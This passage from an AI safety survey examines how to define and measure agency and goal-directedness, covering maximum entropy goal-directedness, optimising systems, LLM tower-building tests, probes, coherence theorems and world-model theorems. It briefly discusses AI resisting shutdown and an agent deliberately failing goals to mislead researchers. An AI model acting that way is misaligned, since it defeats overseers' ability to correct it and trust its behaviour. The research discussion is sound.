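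### When the best-fitting goal is the wrong one

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row and wind that sometimes blew the agent one square closer to the edge. They computed optimal policies for goal regions of different sizes and measured how well the real reward explained each policy. They also used a neural network to search for the utility function that best explained each policy.

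With the smallest goal region, the real reward scored 37.8. The goal that the search found scored slightly lower, at 34.3, because such searches can miss the best answer. With the largest region, the real reward scored 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach and reaching it is weaker evidence that the policy was trying to. The goal that the search found scored much higher, at 35.4. The policy always headed for the nearest part of the large region, so a goal that included only the squares in that part predicted its path more closely than the reward that had produced it.

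The gap was even wider for a policy that moved at random 10% of the time. The real reward scored 2.4, while the search found a goal that scored 26.1. A researcher who knew only the policy's behaviour would have attributed the wrong goal to it with great confidence.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) draws the same distinction in an argument about whether AI systems would resist human override. A high score shows that behaviour fits maximising some objective, but it does not show that the agent has that objective. The difference matters in new situations. If somebody blocked the nearest squares, a policy that aimed for any square in the large region would take another route, whereas a policy with the narrower goal would keep trying to reach the blocked squares.

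MEG depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system, so it may miss this difference. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different parts of the world. Unlike the causal definition, MEG gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and does not require researchers to separate mechanisms from other variables. MacDermott and colleagues concede that the causal definition handles changes better, and suggest that computing MEG after interventions might combine the advantages of both.

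*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since every measure only shows how well a formal model fits a system. The grid results partly support this, because the score changed greatly with the goals allowed. But researchers who fix the same decisions, features and class of goals should get the same score, because it then depends only on the system and its surroundings. The paper's argument is therefore a reason to state those choices rather than to give up measuring.

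### Optimising systems

MEG requires deciding in advance which variables are the system's decisions. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, avoids this by treating the agent and its surroundings as a single physical system. An optimising system is one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way.

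One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate *x* and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2), which moves it downhill on the function (*x*² − 2)². From 1, the next estimate is 1.004. If somebody overwrites the estimate with 1.5 while the program is running, the next one is 1.4985, and the program still ends near 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint counts every number as part of the basin, but a negative estimate leads to −1.414 instead.

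Other cases show what the definition excludes:

- **A ball in a valley** qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes.
- **A satellite** does not, because a push puts it in a new orbit and it never returns to the old one.
- **A bottle cap** keeps water in a bottle, but a drop that gets outside has no tendency to go back in.
- **A tree** qualifies. Somebody can cut it off at the base of the trunk and it will grow a new one.

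The test also excludes the stone's goal of lying where it is, because a stone does not return after someone moves it. It restricts goals by requiring the system to recover from disturbance, whereas MEG and the comparison of agents with devices rely on prediction.

Flint grades optimising systems in three ways. Robustness is the range of disturbances the system can survive. If a ball is rolling into a valley, adding a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it changes. A system made up of a robot and a vase divides clearly, but a tree does not. Retargetability is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target. Altering a few memory cells might make the robot carry the ball to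 the top instead, but changing the shape of a tree's leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells.

Kenton and colleagues object that this does not identify which part of the system is the agent. Retargetability does not help much, since changing almost any part of a system will change where it ends up. Flint accepts that there may be no answer. A person trying to make money needs a liver to succeed, but Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is doing the optimising, just as it is to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

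Flint's definition of an optimising system is enough for some safety questions. The travel company could ask whether the search for Rosa's flight would continue after somebody deleted the notes, ended the conversation or replaced the model. It would not need to decide which of the three was the agent. But the definition also covers rolling balls, so it is not enough to identify systems that might resist shutdown. Flint treats agents with goals as a smaller class of optimising systems, but gives no exact test for membership.

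### Do language models use their full ability?

A system may miss a goal because it isn't trying to reach it or because it can't. MEG does not distinguish between the two, and neither does the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time. Levine describes the time horizon as a way to track agency until somebody defines goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them.

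Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by defining goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities for a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R**] − E[*R*₀]),

where *R* is the system's actual result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R** is the best result possible with the system's abilities. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

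The mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.28 bits whatever the reason for its mistakes. If poor eyesight limits it to 80%, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If it sees perfectly and could always succeed, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world containing three to five blocks. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but the readings were noisy. For a block 8 cm tall, a reading was typically off by about 0.8 cm, and averaging four readings would halve that error.

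To measure a model's ability, the researchers had it estimate the height of one block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers, each built from the two blocks that seemed tallest after errors of that size. If these towers average 17 cm, towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, and the model's own towers average 16.5 cm, the model's GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

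Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was small enough to be due to chance.

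Some of the more able models showed less effort in another task, where the models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them despite random slips and distracting text. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high GD scores because they built as well in the full task as when they only had to build. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect builders when tested separately but did no better than the others on the full task, so their scores were lower.

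Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they managed the whole task themselves, so conversation length was not the main cause. Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model still stayed well below its estimated ability.

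The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something about the models themselves. But if a model is also careless when measuring is its only task, researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing one of those goals instead.

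Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the scores may not hold for newer models. They also tested models trained to reason at length, but these often output made-up environment responses, which made a systematic comparison difficult.

### What internal evidence adds

A system that uses all its abilities may still go the wrong way because it has a false picture of the world. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model received a complete map of a grid as text and moved one step at a time towards a goal square.

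The agent's behaviour mostly fitted the goal. It made fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it completed the intermediate goal of fetching the key and reached the final goal in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from games that keys mean progress. Someone who measured the model's moves only against the goal square would count these detours as random errors.

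Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the grid. For each square, a probe predicted whether it held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe was correct about 70% to 75% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions, but it identified walls poorly.

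The next table compares the model's moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the map that the probe recovered. The last column covers only moves that were wrong on the real grid.

| Walls | Moves that were right on the real grid | Moves that were right on the recovered map | Wrong moves that were right on the recovered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.6% | – |
| 20% of maximum | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
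| 40% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 60% | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 80% | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| Full maze | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across grid sizes, an average of 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the recovered map had been accurate. Someone looking only at behaviour would count all of them as failures to pursue the goal, but many may be sensible moves by a system that is mistaken about where things are. The distinction matters because better information would help a system with false beliefs but could make one with the wrong goal more dangerous. Some of the wrong moves must fit the map by chance, however, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid.

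The internal evidence also does not match the behaviour. On grids without walls, the model never made a wrong move, yet 5.4% of its moves were wrong according to the recovered map. The model must therefore have had better information than the probe could recover. Arghal and colleagues got a closer match by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal instead of one, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to match.

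The results also depend on when the probes are applied. Before the model reasoned about its move, the probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly, and another probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time. After the reasoning, accuracy fell to about 60% for the squares and rose to 66.5% for the next move. Predictions of the next five moves were right 7.3% of the time before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore seems to form a rough plan early and then concentrate on the next step.

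Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether the model uses its map of the grid by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer together, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The recovered map may therefore be a by-product of the calculation that chooses the moves.

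The researchers used these probes to look for positions and plans in a task whose goal they had supplied. Finding a goal that nobody supplied would be harder, because researchers would have to guess what to look for. They would also need to show that changing the internal representation of that goal changes what the system does.

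## What can be proved once an agent is defined

Several definitions of an agent are fruitful in Carnap's sense, because they lead to theorems. But each theorem applies only to systems that meet the definition it assumes, and the definitions differ greatly.

### Consistent preferences

The best-known theorem dates from the 1940s and is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Its agent is anything that has preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Levine lists four axioms for these preferences:

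1. **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. **Transitivity.** Its preferences do not run in a circle.
3. **Continuity.** A very small change in the probabilities does not abruptly reverse a preference.
4. **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

If the preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

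Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω),

where *L*(ω) is the probability of outcome ω under *L*. In other words, the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, like a temperature scale.

Suppose Rosa likes Lisbon best, Rome second and staying at home least, and we give Lisbon a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The continuity axiom implies that she likes some gamble between Lisbon and home exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Rome. If that gamble has a 70% chance of Lisbon, Rome has a utility of 0.7. The independence axiom implies that she can swap Rome for that gamble inside any other lottery, so an even chance of Rome or home is worth the same to her as a 35% chance of Lisbon and a 65% chance of home. Every lottery over these three outcomes can be reduced in this way to a gamble between Lisbon and home, and the chance of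 Lisbon in that gamble is the lottery's expected utility.

Real systems might come to satisfy the axioms because breaking them can be costly. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with, but with less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that are well described as maximising something. Such arguments, called coherence arguments, have led some safety researchers to expect that advanced AI will pursue goals.

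The safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this does not follow. Suppose a robot only twitches, and let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if its policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The robot maximises this function perfectly. The same construction works for every policy, and the Breaker used it on the stone. So we can't predict anything about what a system will do from knowing only that it maximises some utility function, and we have no reason on that basis to expect it to resist being switched off.

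One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers a world without chance in which only the state at some final time has value, so behaviour can be inconsistent. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from wherever it starts. If it goes to the kitchen from the hall but to the garden from the stairs, its choices are consistent only if it is indifferent between the kitchen and the garden. But the restriction assumes that the system cares about how the world ends up, which is most of what the coherence argument was supposed to establish.

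Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes systems towards pursuing goals. This is plausible for a system that already cares about outcomes, but inconsistently, since it would get more of what it wants by removing the inconsistencies, but the twitching robot has no such reason to change.

The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step in the argument, denying that any theorem shows that agents who fail to maximise expected utility must pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none. An agent with incomplete preferences might avoid such strategies. Suppose Rosa cannot compare a week by the sea with a week in the mountains, even if somebody adds £10 to one of them. She might swap the sea plus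 £10 for the mountains, then swap the mountains for the sea alone, and be £10 worse off. Her preferences violate the completeness axiom, but she can avoid this loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up.

A prediction about shutdown needs evidence of the system's goals as well as its consistency. Training supplies some evidence of the goals, because reinforcement learning rewards particular results. But Levine warns that a trained system often does not adopt the reward as its goal.

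### Agents that adapt to changes in the world

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not require the agent's beliefs to be true. According to *Robust agents learn causal world models*, the 1970 good regulator theorem proves only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. That response could be the same in every state, and few people would call such a controller a model of anything. People often cite the theorem as proof of a much stronger claim, that anything good at controlling a system must contain a model of it.

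Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt wrote that 2024 paper to prove something closer to the popular version. They start from the idea that agents would act differently if they knew that the consequences of their actions had changed, as Kenton and colleagues proposed, but their theorem demands far more. Its agent must choose almost as well as possible after every one of a large family of changes, without any retraining. The theorem also needs these conditions:

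- Each change fixes, shifts or flips a variable without regard to the others, or hides something the agent normally observes. Researchers can also apply one of two changes at random.
- The agent knows which change is in force.
- The researchers know which variables matter and what the agent's utility function is.
- The agent's decision does not influence the variables on which its utility depends.
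- No single decision is best in all circumstances.

The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor has to give a painkiller to everybody on a ward or to nobody. Some patients have an infection and some have an inflammation, but the researcher cannot observe either condition. The researcher knows only the drug's benefit minus its side effects for each kind of patient, which is −1 for a patient with neither condition, 1 with the infection alone, 3 with the inflammation alone, and 5 with both.

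1. The researcher cures everybody's infection. If a share *p* of the patients have the inflammation, the drug is worth 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 per patient.
2. The researcher then replaces some of these patients with patients cured of both conditions, for whom the drug is worth −1. If a share *q* of the ward are still of the first kind, the average value is *q*(4*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = 4*pq* − 1.
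3. An ideal doctor prescribes the drug only while this is above zero. If the doctor stops when *q* falls to 50%, then 4*p* × 0.5 = 1, so *p* is 50%.
4. As a thought experiment, the researcher now gives everybody the infection and again mixes in patients cured of both conditions. If *p′* is the share of infected patients with the inflammation, the drug is worth 5*p′* + (1 − *p′*) = 4*p′* + 1 to the average infected patient. If the doctor stops prescribing when infected patients fall to 20% of the ward, then 0.2(4*p′* + 1) = 0.8, so *p′* is 75%.

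Infecting people raises the share with inflammation from 50% to 75%, so the infection causes inflammation. The researcher learned this just by watching the doctor's prescriptions. A doctor without this knowledge or equivalent information could not have switched prescriptions at the right points.

Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent is optimal, repeating this procedure recovers the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. Exceptions require a coincidence. For example, the agent can ignore a variable that affects only how much the utility varies and not its average. If the agent has some regret, the graph may leave out weak causes, and the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to the regret while it is small. They also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after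 such changes.

They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a decision between two options. The task was to work out which variable caused the other. When they allowed a regret of up to 30% of the difference in value between the options, the method found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents were simulations that made random mistakes within this limit. The results show that the method tolerates errors, but the experiment did not extract a causal model from a trained system.

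The conclusion fails if "agent" means anything that adapts to some changes. For example, a doctor who adjusts prescriptions only when told how common the inflammation is can do so perfectly without knowing what causes the inflammation. Richens and Everitt expect such partly adaptable agents to reveal part of the causal model. The theorem also excludes Kenton and colleagues' mouse, because its choice affects where it ends up, and most robots and software agents for the same reason. Richens and Everitt think they could remove this restriction, since it mainly simplifies the proof.

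### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a second theorem without that restriction. It keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. The agent is a policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can require a certain state or action now, at the next time step or eventually. Goals can also be combined in sequences, or as alternatives of which the agent needs to achieve only one. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of goals in its longest sequence.

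To count as an agent, a policy must achieve each goal up to some depth with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The environment must have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change over time. Every state must be visible to the agent and reachable from every other state.

The term "world model" has many uses in AI, from learned simulators to programs that generate video, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. Richens and colleagues mean something narrow, an estimate of *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that the policy alone determines such an estimate, with an error of at most

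√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method again looks for the point where a choice changes. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. The researcher asks it either to press a green button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or to press a red button and then have it open more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so a good robot presses red. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it presses green. The switch shows that the door opens roughly 70% of the time, even if nobody but the robot has ever pushed it.

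The formula implies that an agent needs detailed knowledge of its environment to succeed at long tasks, even if it succeeds rarely. If the true probability is 0.5, a perfect agent for goals of depth 101 reveals it to within 0.07. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent on goals of depth 1,001 reveals it just as accurately. Rare events are an exception. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error could be more than four times that probability, so a capable agent may know very little about unlikely disasters.

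Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on an agent that had learned from random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training data, the agent could pursue deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in line with the formula. This happened even though the agent always failed at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. The result is encouraging evidence, but the environment was far simpler than the internet.

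The paper presents the theorem as an answer to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. The answer holds for robots that can pursue long and varied goals, which Brooks's robots did not need to do.

Several looser meanings of "agent" would make the conclusion false:

- **An agent that cares only about the next step.** Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent needs no world model. Its choice between two buttons shows at most which is more likely to work at once, and each probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.
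- **An agent with a single goal.** With the numbers used earlier, the can-collecting robot does best by searching when its battery is high and recharging when it is low. This remains true whatever the chance that a search drains a high battery, so the robot's behaviour reveals nothing about that chance.
- **An agent that tosses coins.** Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. A robot that tossed a coin to choose between green and red would succeed half the time for every *k*. That is never less than half the best possible, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door.
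- **An agent whose goals concern only what it observes.** Cifuentes also covers agents that cannot see the whole state, and even ones that see nothing. This is possible because the goals still refer to the true state, so the agent has to know the odds to choose the right button. If its goals referred only to its observations, an agent that always saw the same thing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

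For agents that never choose at random, Cifuentes uses simpler goals than the original proof. Each goal offers two alternative sequences instead of a very large number, and the error of the recovered model shrinks faster as the goals get deeper. He also notes that the goals have no deadline. In the proof for agents that cannot see the whole state, the best strategy after the first choice is to move at random until the right situations come up, and adding a deadline might make the result false.

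An agent that satisfies the conditions of one theorem may not satisfy those of the other. To reach its goals on an unchanged ward, an agent needs to know how often patients have both the infection and the inflammation, and how its actions affect them. It does not need to know which condition causes the other unless somebody changes one of them from outside. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

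Researchers hope to use the method to extract a world model from a capable agent whose inner workings nobody understands, and then check the agent's plans against it. This assumes that the agent tries to achieve every goal it receives. An agent that deliberately failed some of them could lead researchers to infer the wrong probabilities.

### Utility maximisers and active predictors

Both theorems about world models treat the agent's purpose as known. Levine compares two mathematical descriptions of agents that put the purpose in different places. In both, the agent has a world model with two parts: *p*(*x* | *z*), the probability of observation *x* when the hidden state of the world is *z*, and a rule for how actions change that state. The agent also has a belief *q*, which gives each hidden state a probability.

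| | Utility maximiser | Active predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Economics and game theory | Theoretical neuroscience |
| Purpose | A utility function *u* over complete runs τ | A distribution *g* over observations, which gives high probability to the ones the agent wants |
| Updating beliefs | Exact: *q*(*z*) ∝ *p*(*x* \| *z*) × the earlier probability of *z* | Approximate: pick the belief with the lowest free energy from an allowed set |
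| Choosing a policy | Maximise the expected value of *u*(τ) | Minimise expected free energy |

The second picture rests on surprise. An event with probability *P* has a surprise of −log *P*, so unlikely events are more surprising. After an observation *x*, the free energy of a belief *q* is

*F*(*q*, *x*) = KL(*q* ‖ *q**) − log *P*(*x*),

where *q** is the exact answer from Bayes' rule, *P*(*x*) is the probability the agent gave to *x* beforehand, and KL(*q* ‖ *q**) = Σ *q*(*z*) log [*q*(*z*)/*q**(*z*)] measures how far *q* is from *q**. Suppose an animal can only be 50% or 90% confident that a predator is near, and the exact answer is 80%. The gap is 0.32 bits for 50% and 0.05 bits for 90%, so it settles on 90%. The approximation is useful because exact updating takes far too much computation when the world has many possible states.

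The active predictor scores a policy π by

ℱ(π) = Σ(*t*) E[−log *g*(*x*ₜ)] − Σ(*t*) *I*(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ),

where *I*(*z*ₜ; *x*ₜ) is the information that the observation at time *t* should give about the hidden state. Lower scores are better. Levine's example is a creature that "expects" to be warm, finds cold surprising and so puts on a coat. Suppose *g* gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, and that the creature will be warm 90% of the time with the coat and 30% without it. The first term is 0.47 bits with the coat and 2.37 without. If the creature senses its temperature exactly, the information is worth 0.47 and 0.88 bits, so the scores are 0 and 1.49, and it puts on the coat.

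A utility maximiser with *u*(τ) = Σ log *g*(*x*ₜ) would also put on the coat, because maximising this utility is the same as minimising the first term. The two agents differ in whether they value information for its own sake. Suppose that on the last step of a run, the creature can look behind a door that hides either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and that it likes every view equally. The active predictor looks because it gains one bit, while the utility maximiser is indifferent because it has no later decision for the information to improve. Without *g* and the information term, a system that only tried to avoid surprising itself would seek out a dark, quiet room and stay there.

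The active predictor is the more realistic picture in one respect, because its beliefs are limited, but the causal theorem applies to the first picture. Researchers can use the theorem to infer what an agent knows only if they already know its utility function. Levine notes that nobody can infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. For example, a drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may be trying to deliver it using a bad map, or may have a good map and be trying to cause an accident.

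The proof of the causal theorem assumes that researchers can read off the agent's exact probability of taking each action, as often as they like. In practice, each experiment yields one action. Estimating a single probability near one half to within five percentage points takes about 400 trials, and the method has to find many switching points. Levine's open problem for this part of the survey is how many experiments are enough to recover the graph and the probabilities to a given accuracy, and how that number grows with the agent's regret. He suggests starting with environments that have only two variables.

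### Does agent-like behaviour require agent-like structure?

Levine also stresses that the causal theorem does not establish how an agent represents its model of the world internally, or whether it does so at all. The same is true of the general-agent theorem. A program that only looks up the best action for each possible history and goal in an enormous table meets the definition in *General agents contain world models*. Anybody who questioned this program about the sticky door would recover the right probability, even though the program never predicts anything or compares plans.

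This lookup table is the standard counterexample to the idea that whatever behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Scott Garrabrant raised the question in a short 2019 post. Agent-like structure usually involves some kind of search, according to LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page. The wiki page *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that agent-like behaviour probably comes with agent-like structure, but nobody has yet stated this conjecture precisely enough to prove it.

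One reply is that such tables are too big to exist. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner has only four possible observations, but a table of every observation history up to ten steps long needs 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 entries. For 1,000 steps it needs about 10⁶⁰², far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that even the most efficient encoding of a table grows with the number of entries, so a program that computes the answers is eventually shorter. A limit on program length can therefore exclude the table.

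Ruling out lookup tables does not rule out every program that lacks search and a representation of a goal. The rule "suck if the square is dirty, otherwise move" has neither, and it replaces the whole table in one line. A theorem that success requires such structure would have to use tasks so varied that no short list of reactions could do well at them. *My research agenda in agent foundations* calls for a proof along these lines, that anything successful in a wide range of worlds must work out which world it is in and choose its actions accordingly. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* describes a 2024 project that tried to make the question exact but was too short for the team to find and prove a theorem.

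Another reply is that somebody has to fill in the table, and running a search may be the only practical way to find the right entries. A longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like structure to be in the program, in its history, or in the process that brought it to our attention. Kenton and colleagues treated the thermostat in much the same way, by counting its designers as part of the agent. This makes the conjecture easier to defend but less useful for safety. Training is a kind of search, so every trained policy would satisfy the conjecture, including one that now only reacts.

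The difference between a table and a planner matters for safety because tests cover only some situations. *Behavior versus structure* argues that a system that behaves like an agent on a limited set of inputs may not do so on others, whereas a system with agent-like structure will. If somebody blocks the usual route, a planner can look for another, but a table that covers only the tested cases has no entry for the new situation.

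Researchers can also look for structure directly. *Robust agents learn causal world models* describes work on a language model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the board internally, and when researchers changed that representation, its predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training. A lookup table would have no such representation to change. But the model was predicting legal moves, not trying to win, so the experiment found a representation of the world but not a goal or a search for ways to achieve one.

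## Whether conceptual work on agency pays

Researchers in agent foundations define agents and prove theorems about them, looking for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they behave. They could instead be testing existing AI systems or campaigning for regulation. Much of the field began at MIRI as research on "highly reliable agent designs", which covered decision theory, embedded agency and related problems. Even supporters of the field disagree about how it would make AI safer.

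### Four cases for the work

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four arguments that people often run together.

| Case | What the work would do for safety | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Improve understanding of some relevant topics | Some of the results are useful, even if other research matters more |
| Deconfusion | Help researchers foresee, notice and fix safety problems | Even an imprecise theory of agents helps |
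| Precise specification | Let developers build an advanced AI that they understand from the ground up | A precise theory exists, and developers can use it in practice |
| Prediction | Let researchers predict roughly what any advanced AI will do | A precise theory covers even systems whose inner workings nobody understands |

Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend, but it doesn't help a funder choose between this work and other safety research. The other three cases involve a much stronger claim, that this work is the most important kind of safety research and that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without it.

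Rice and Manheim use logic to express the difference between specification and prediction. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict how the AI system *x* will act. Specification requires a theory that makes *P*(*x*) true for at least one advanced system, while prediction requires a theory that makes it true for all of them. An engineer can build a safe bridge by using only designs she understands, but an inspector has to judge whatever bridge somebody has built. A safe design will not help much if companies don't use it and keep training neural networks that nobody understands.

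Critics doubt both that a precise theory exists and that it would help. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Rohin Shah thinks that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise to support long chains of inference. If each step in an argument is 80% reliable, a conclusion four steps away is about 41% reliable, compared with about 96% if each step is 99% reliable. Daniel Dewey, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that AIXI is precise but does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

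The work could also do harm if it helped developers build more capable AI sooner. Wei Dai, who has defended decision theory as a way to understand how AI might fail, gave this risk as a reason for stopping his own research on the subject.

In Rice and Manheim's formula, the agenda is promising if AI safety matters, safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and at least one of the three stronger cases holds. The second condition is too strict for a funder who can pay for both kinds of research, and Rice and Manheim note wide agreement that a mixture of the two is valuable.

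The formula also leaves out time. Suppose a funder sees a 50% chance that researchers can find a precise theory, a 50% chance that developers could then use it, and a 20% chance that the theory would arrive before superintelligence. The chance of all three is 5%. If the funder expected superintelligence later and raised the last figure to 60%, the total would rise to 15%. So people who agree about the philosophy can still disagree about whether to fund the work.

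### "We are confused about agency"

Supporters of deconfusion often sum up their case in the slogan "We are confused about agency". *We are confused about agency*, a forum post by someone who works in the field, argues with about 65% confidence that the slogan is wrong. It takes confusion to mean lacking even the concepts needed to discuss a subject. But statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already have powerful concepts for describing agents, and these fields share many of them.

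The post compares agency to biological life. Evolution explains a great deal about living things, most of them carry genetic information in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what they can do. But living things use many different mechanisms, and no short theory covers them all. Similarly, agents may solve common problems in similar ways, and there may still be no single clean theory of agency.

The author therefore recommends working on narrower questions that matter for safety, such as what it means for a system to reliably allow another system to correct it, and how to build a powerful learning system whose knowledge people can read. Allowing correction bears on whether a system trusts people, and readable knowledge bears on whether people can trust the system. The author would accept the slogan "We are confused about AI alignment".

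One critic in the discussion replied that the original slogan means that the current paradigm, expected-utility maximisation, has anomalies that point to a better one, not that researchers lack concepts. The author answered that the paradigm works well for ideal agents and that there may be no elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should become the ideal theory as the limits disappear. This is a reasonable test for a proposed theory, but it does not show that such a theory exists.

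A different critic argued that answering the narrow questions requires answering the general one. An advanced AI may modify itself, so researchers cannot know whether it will keep accepting correction unless they know which parts of a mind survive such changes. This is a serious problem for any proposal that has to work for every possible AI, but less so if developers can choose a design that changes itself only in ways they understand. The author similarly says that designing something predictable is often easier than checking an arbitrary design.

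### What the analogies support

The critic who wants a new paradigm compared today's researchers to physicists before Einstein, who could have defended their ideas of space and time by pointing to the equations that used them successfully. The author replied that Einstein began with a specific problem, the fact that light has the same measured speed for observers moving at different speeds. This supports starting with a narrow question, although Einstein's answer changed the general concepts of space and time.

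The comparison has another weakness. Physicists had measurements that their theory could not explain, whereas many problems with expected-utility theory arise because real agents lack the unlimited computation it assumes. Friction may be a better comparison, since mechanics without friction is elegant, but engineers still use different models of friction for different materials and conditions.

The history of biology gives each side some support. Before Darwin, biologists had a large body of organised knowledge, including Linnaeus's classification of species, but lacked the concept of natural selection. In 1900 they had that concept but did not know how genes regulate one another. Having many useful concepts is poor evidence that no important ones are missing. But people could make this argument at any stage of any science, so it cannot show that agency is unusually confusing now.

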